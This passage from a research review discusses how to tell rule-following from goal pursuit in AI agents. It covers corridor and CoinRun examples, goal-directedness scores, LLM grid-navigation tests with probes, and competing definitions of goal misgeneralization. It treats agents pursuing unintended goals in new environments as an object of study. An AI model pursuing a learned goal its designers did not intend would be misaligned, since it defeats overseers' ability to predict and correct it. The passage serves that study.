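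A character that presses right 39 times in the plain corridor, with just enough time to reach the end, would get the maximum score of 39 × ln 4, or about 54. The score would be the same whether the assumed goal is reaching the last cell or horizontal position, because right is the only best action at every step. MEG would therefore rate a blind habit of pressing right as highly as any policy. The device explanation can be preferred to goal pursuit in this corridor, but MEG has no rule-based alternative to compare with goal pursuit.

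MacDermott and colleagues stress that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal can be a function of the policy's own actions, so that score is uninformative. In a plain corridor, horizontal position is almost as uninformative, because it just counts the presses to the right. It becomes more informative when getting further right requires actions other than pressing right.

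MacDermott and colleagues also found that easier goals give lower scores. In a 4-by-10 grid, the score of an optimal policy fell as they enlarged the goal area, because more policies could do well by accident. By the same reasoning, finishing CoinRun levels should be weaker evidence of goal pursuit than it seems, since even random play completes some of them. They suggest that a "true" goal, unlike a spurious one, might still predict behaviour when the environment changes, but they leave this to future work.

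*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of generating a policy. One picks a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it, and the other picks a policy at random. The score is the ratio of the probabilities that each would produce the observed policy. In the plain corridor, placing a reward in one random cell would produce "always right" with probability about 1/40. Choosing an action at random for each of the 39 cells before the last would produce it with probability 1/4³⁹. The ratio would be more than 10²¹ to 1 in favour of the goal, because the alternative is now an arbitrary list of actions instead of a simple rule.

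*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate a lack of skill from a lack of motivation. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by making full use of its capabilities, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is full use. If random play completes 30% of mirror-image CoinRun levels, the agent's skill at moving left would allow 60%, and the agent completes 57%, it would score 0.9. But that skill is hard to measure separately. Researchers can give a language model another task that needs the same skill, but they can't instruct a CoinRun agent to go left.

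Work from 2026 has not settled on one definition of goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines it as an agent remaining robustly capable in new environments while pursuing the wrong goal, and does not compare goals with devices. A rightward rule could qualify on levels with relocated coins, where it reliably gets as far right as possible, but not if the new levels also contained pockets. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies the term to an agent that gets stuck when the goal or the lava in its grid moves, which looks more like a capability failure under the 2022 definition. Because the agent's policy is a readable decision tree, the researchers could see before testing it that it hadn't learned the general goal.

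Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with measurements inside the network. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text. Reflecting the grid, rotating it or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference to its performance. This shows what indifference to direction looks like in a test, but it isn't evidence about CoinRun agents, because the model could see the whole grid and was told to reach a marked goal. The model could still be distracted when a grid contained a key but no door. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

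Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. A similar probe could test whether a CoinRun network encodes which side the end wall is on. The experimenter would still have to change that internal signal to find out whether it affects the agent's actions.

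### Whether the distinction matters

The difference between following a rule to move right and trying to get as far right as possible matters in practice. Suppose someone wants to keep the character out of the right half of a level. A high barrier is enough if the agent follows the rule, but if it is trying to get as far right as it can, they also have to block every detour it might find.

A goal description can also help predict behaviour. Brown and Young fitted one score to each of 24 objects using some of their maze agents' choices between pairs, and the scores predicted most of the choices left out of the fitting. The training did not require the agents to be that consistent. A list of separate reactions, one for each pair, would have fitted the known choices but predicted nothing about the others.

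In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, partly because goals can always be specified more finely. A mouse that goes to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise argues that describing a system as an agent is optional, and that there are generally many ways to do it.

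The same 39 presses in the corridor favour the rule by 10 to 1, the goal by 7 to 1 or the goal by more than 10²¹ to 1, depending on the noise model and the alternative used for comparison, so none of these figures should be treated as a property of the agent.

But their argument doesn't make the three descriptions equivalent. An experimenter can observe whether a character in a pocket goes left or keeps pressing right, regardless of how anyone defines a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves ask whether the mouse would go for cheese in another grid, which could also be tested.

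If a fixed rule included enough reactions to match a maximiser on every level, no behavioural test could tell the two apart. Calling the agent a rule-follower or a maximiser would then be a choice of description, as with the thermostat, and the shorter description would usually be more convenient. The two might still respond differently to further training or to edits to the network's hidden layers, and the choice would then affect predictions again.
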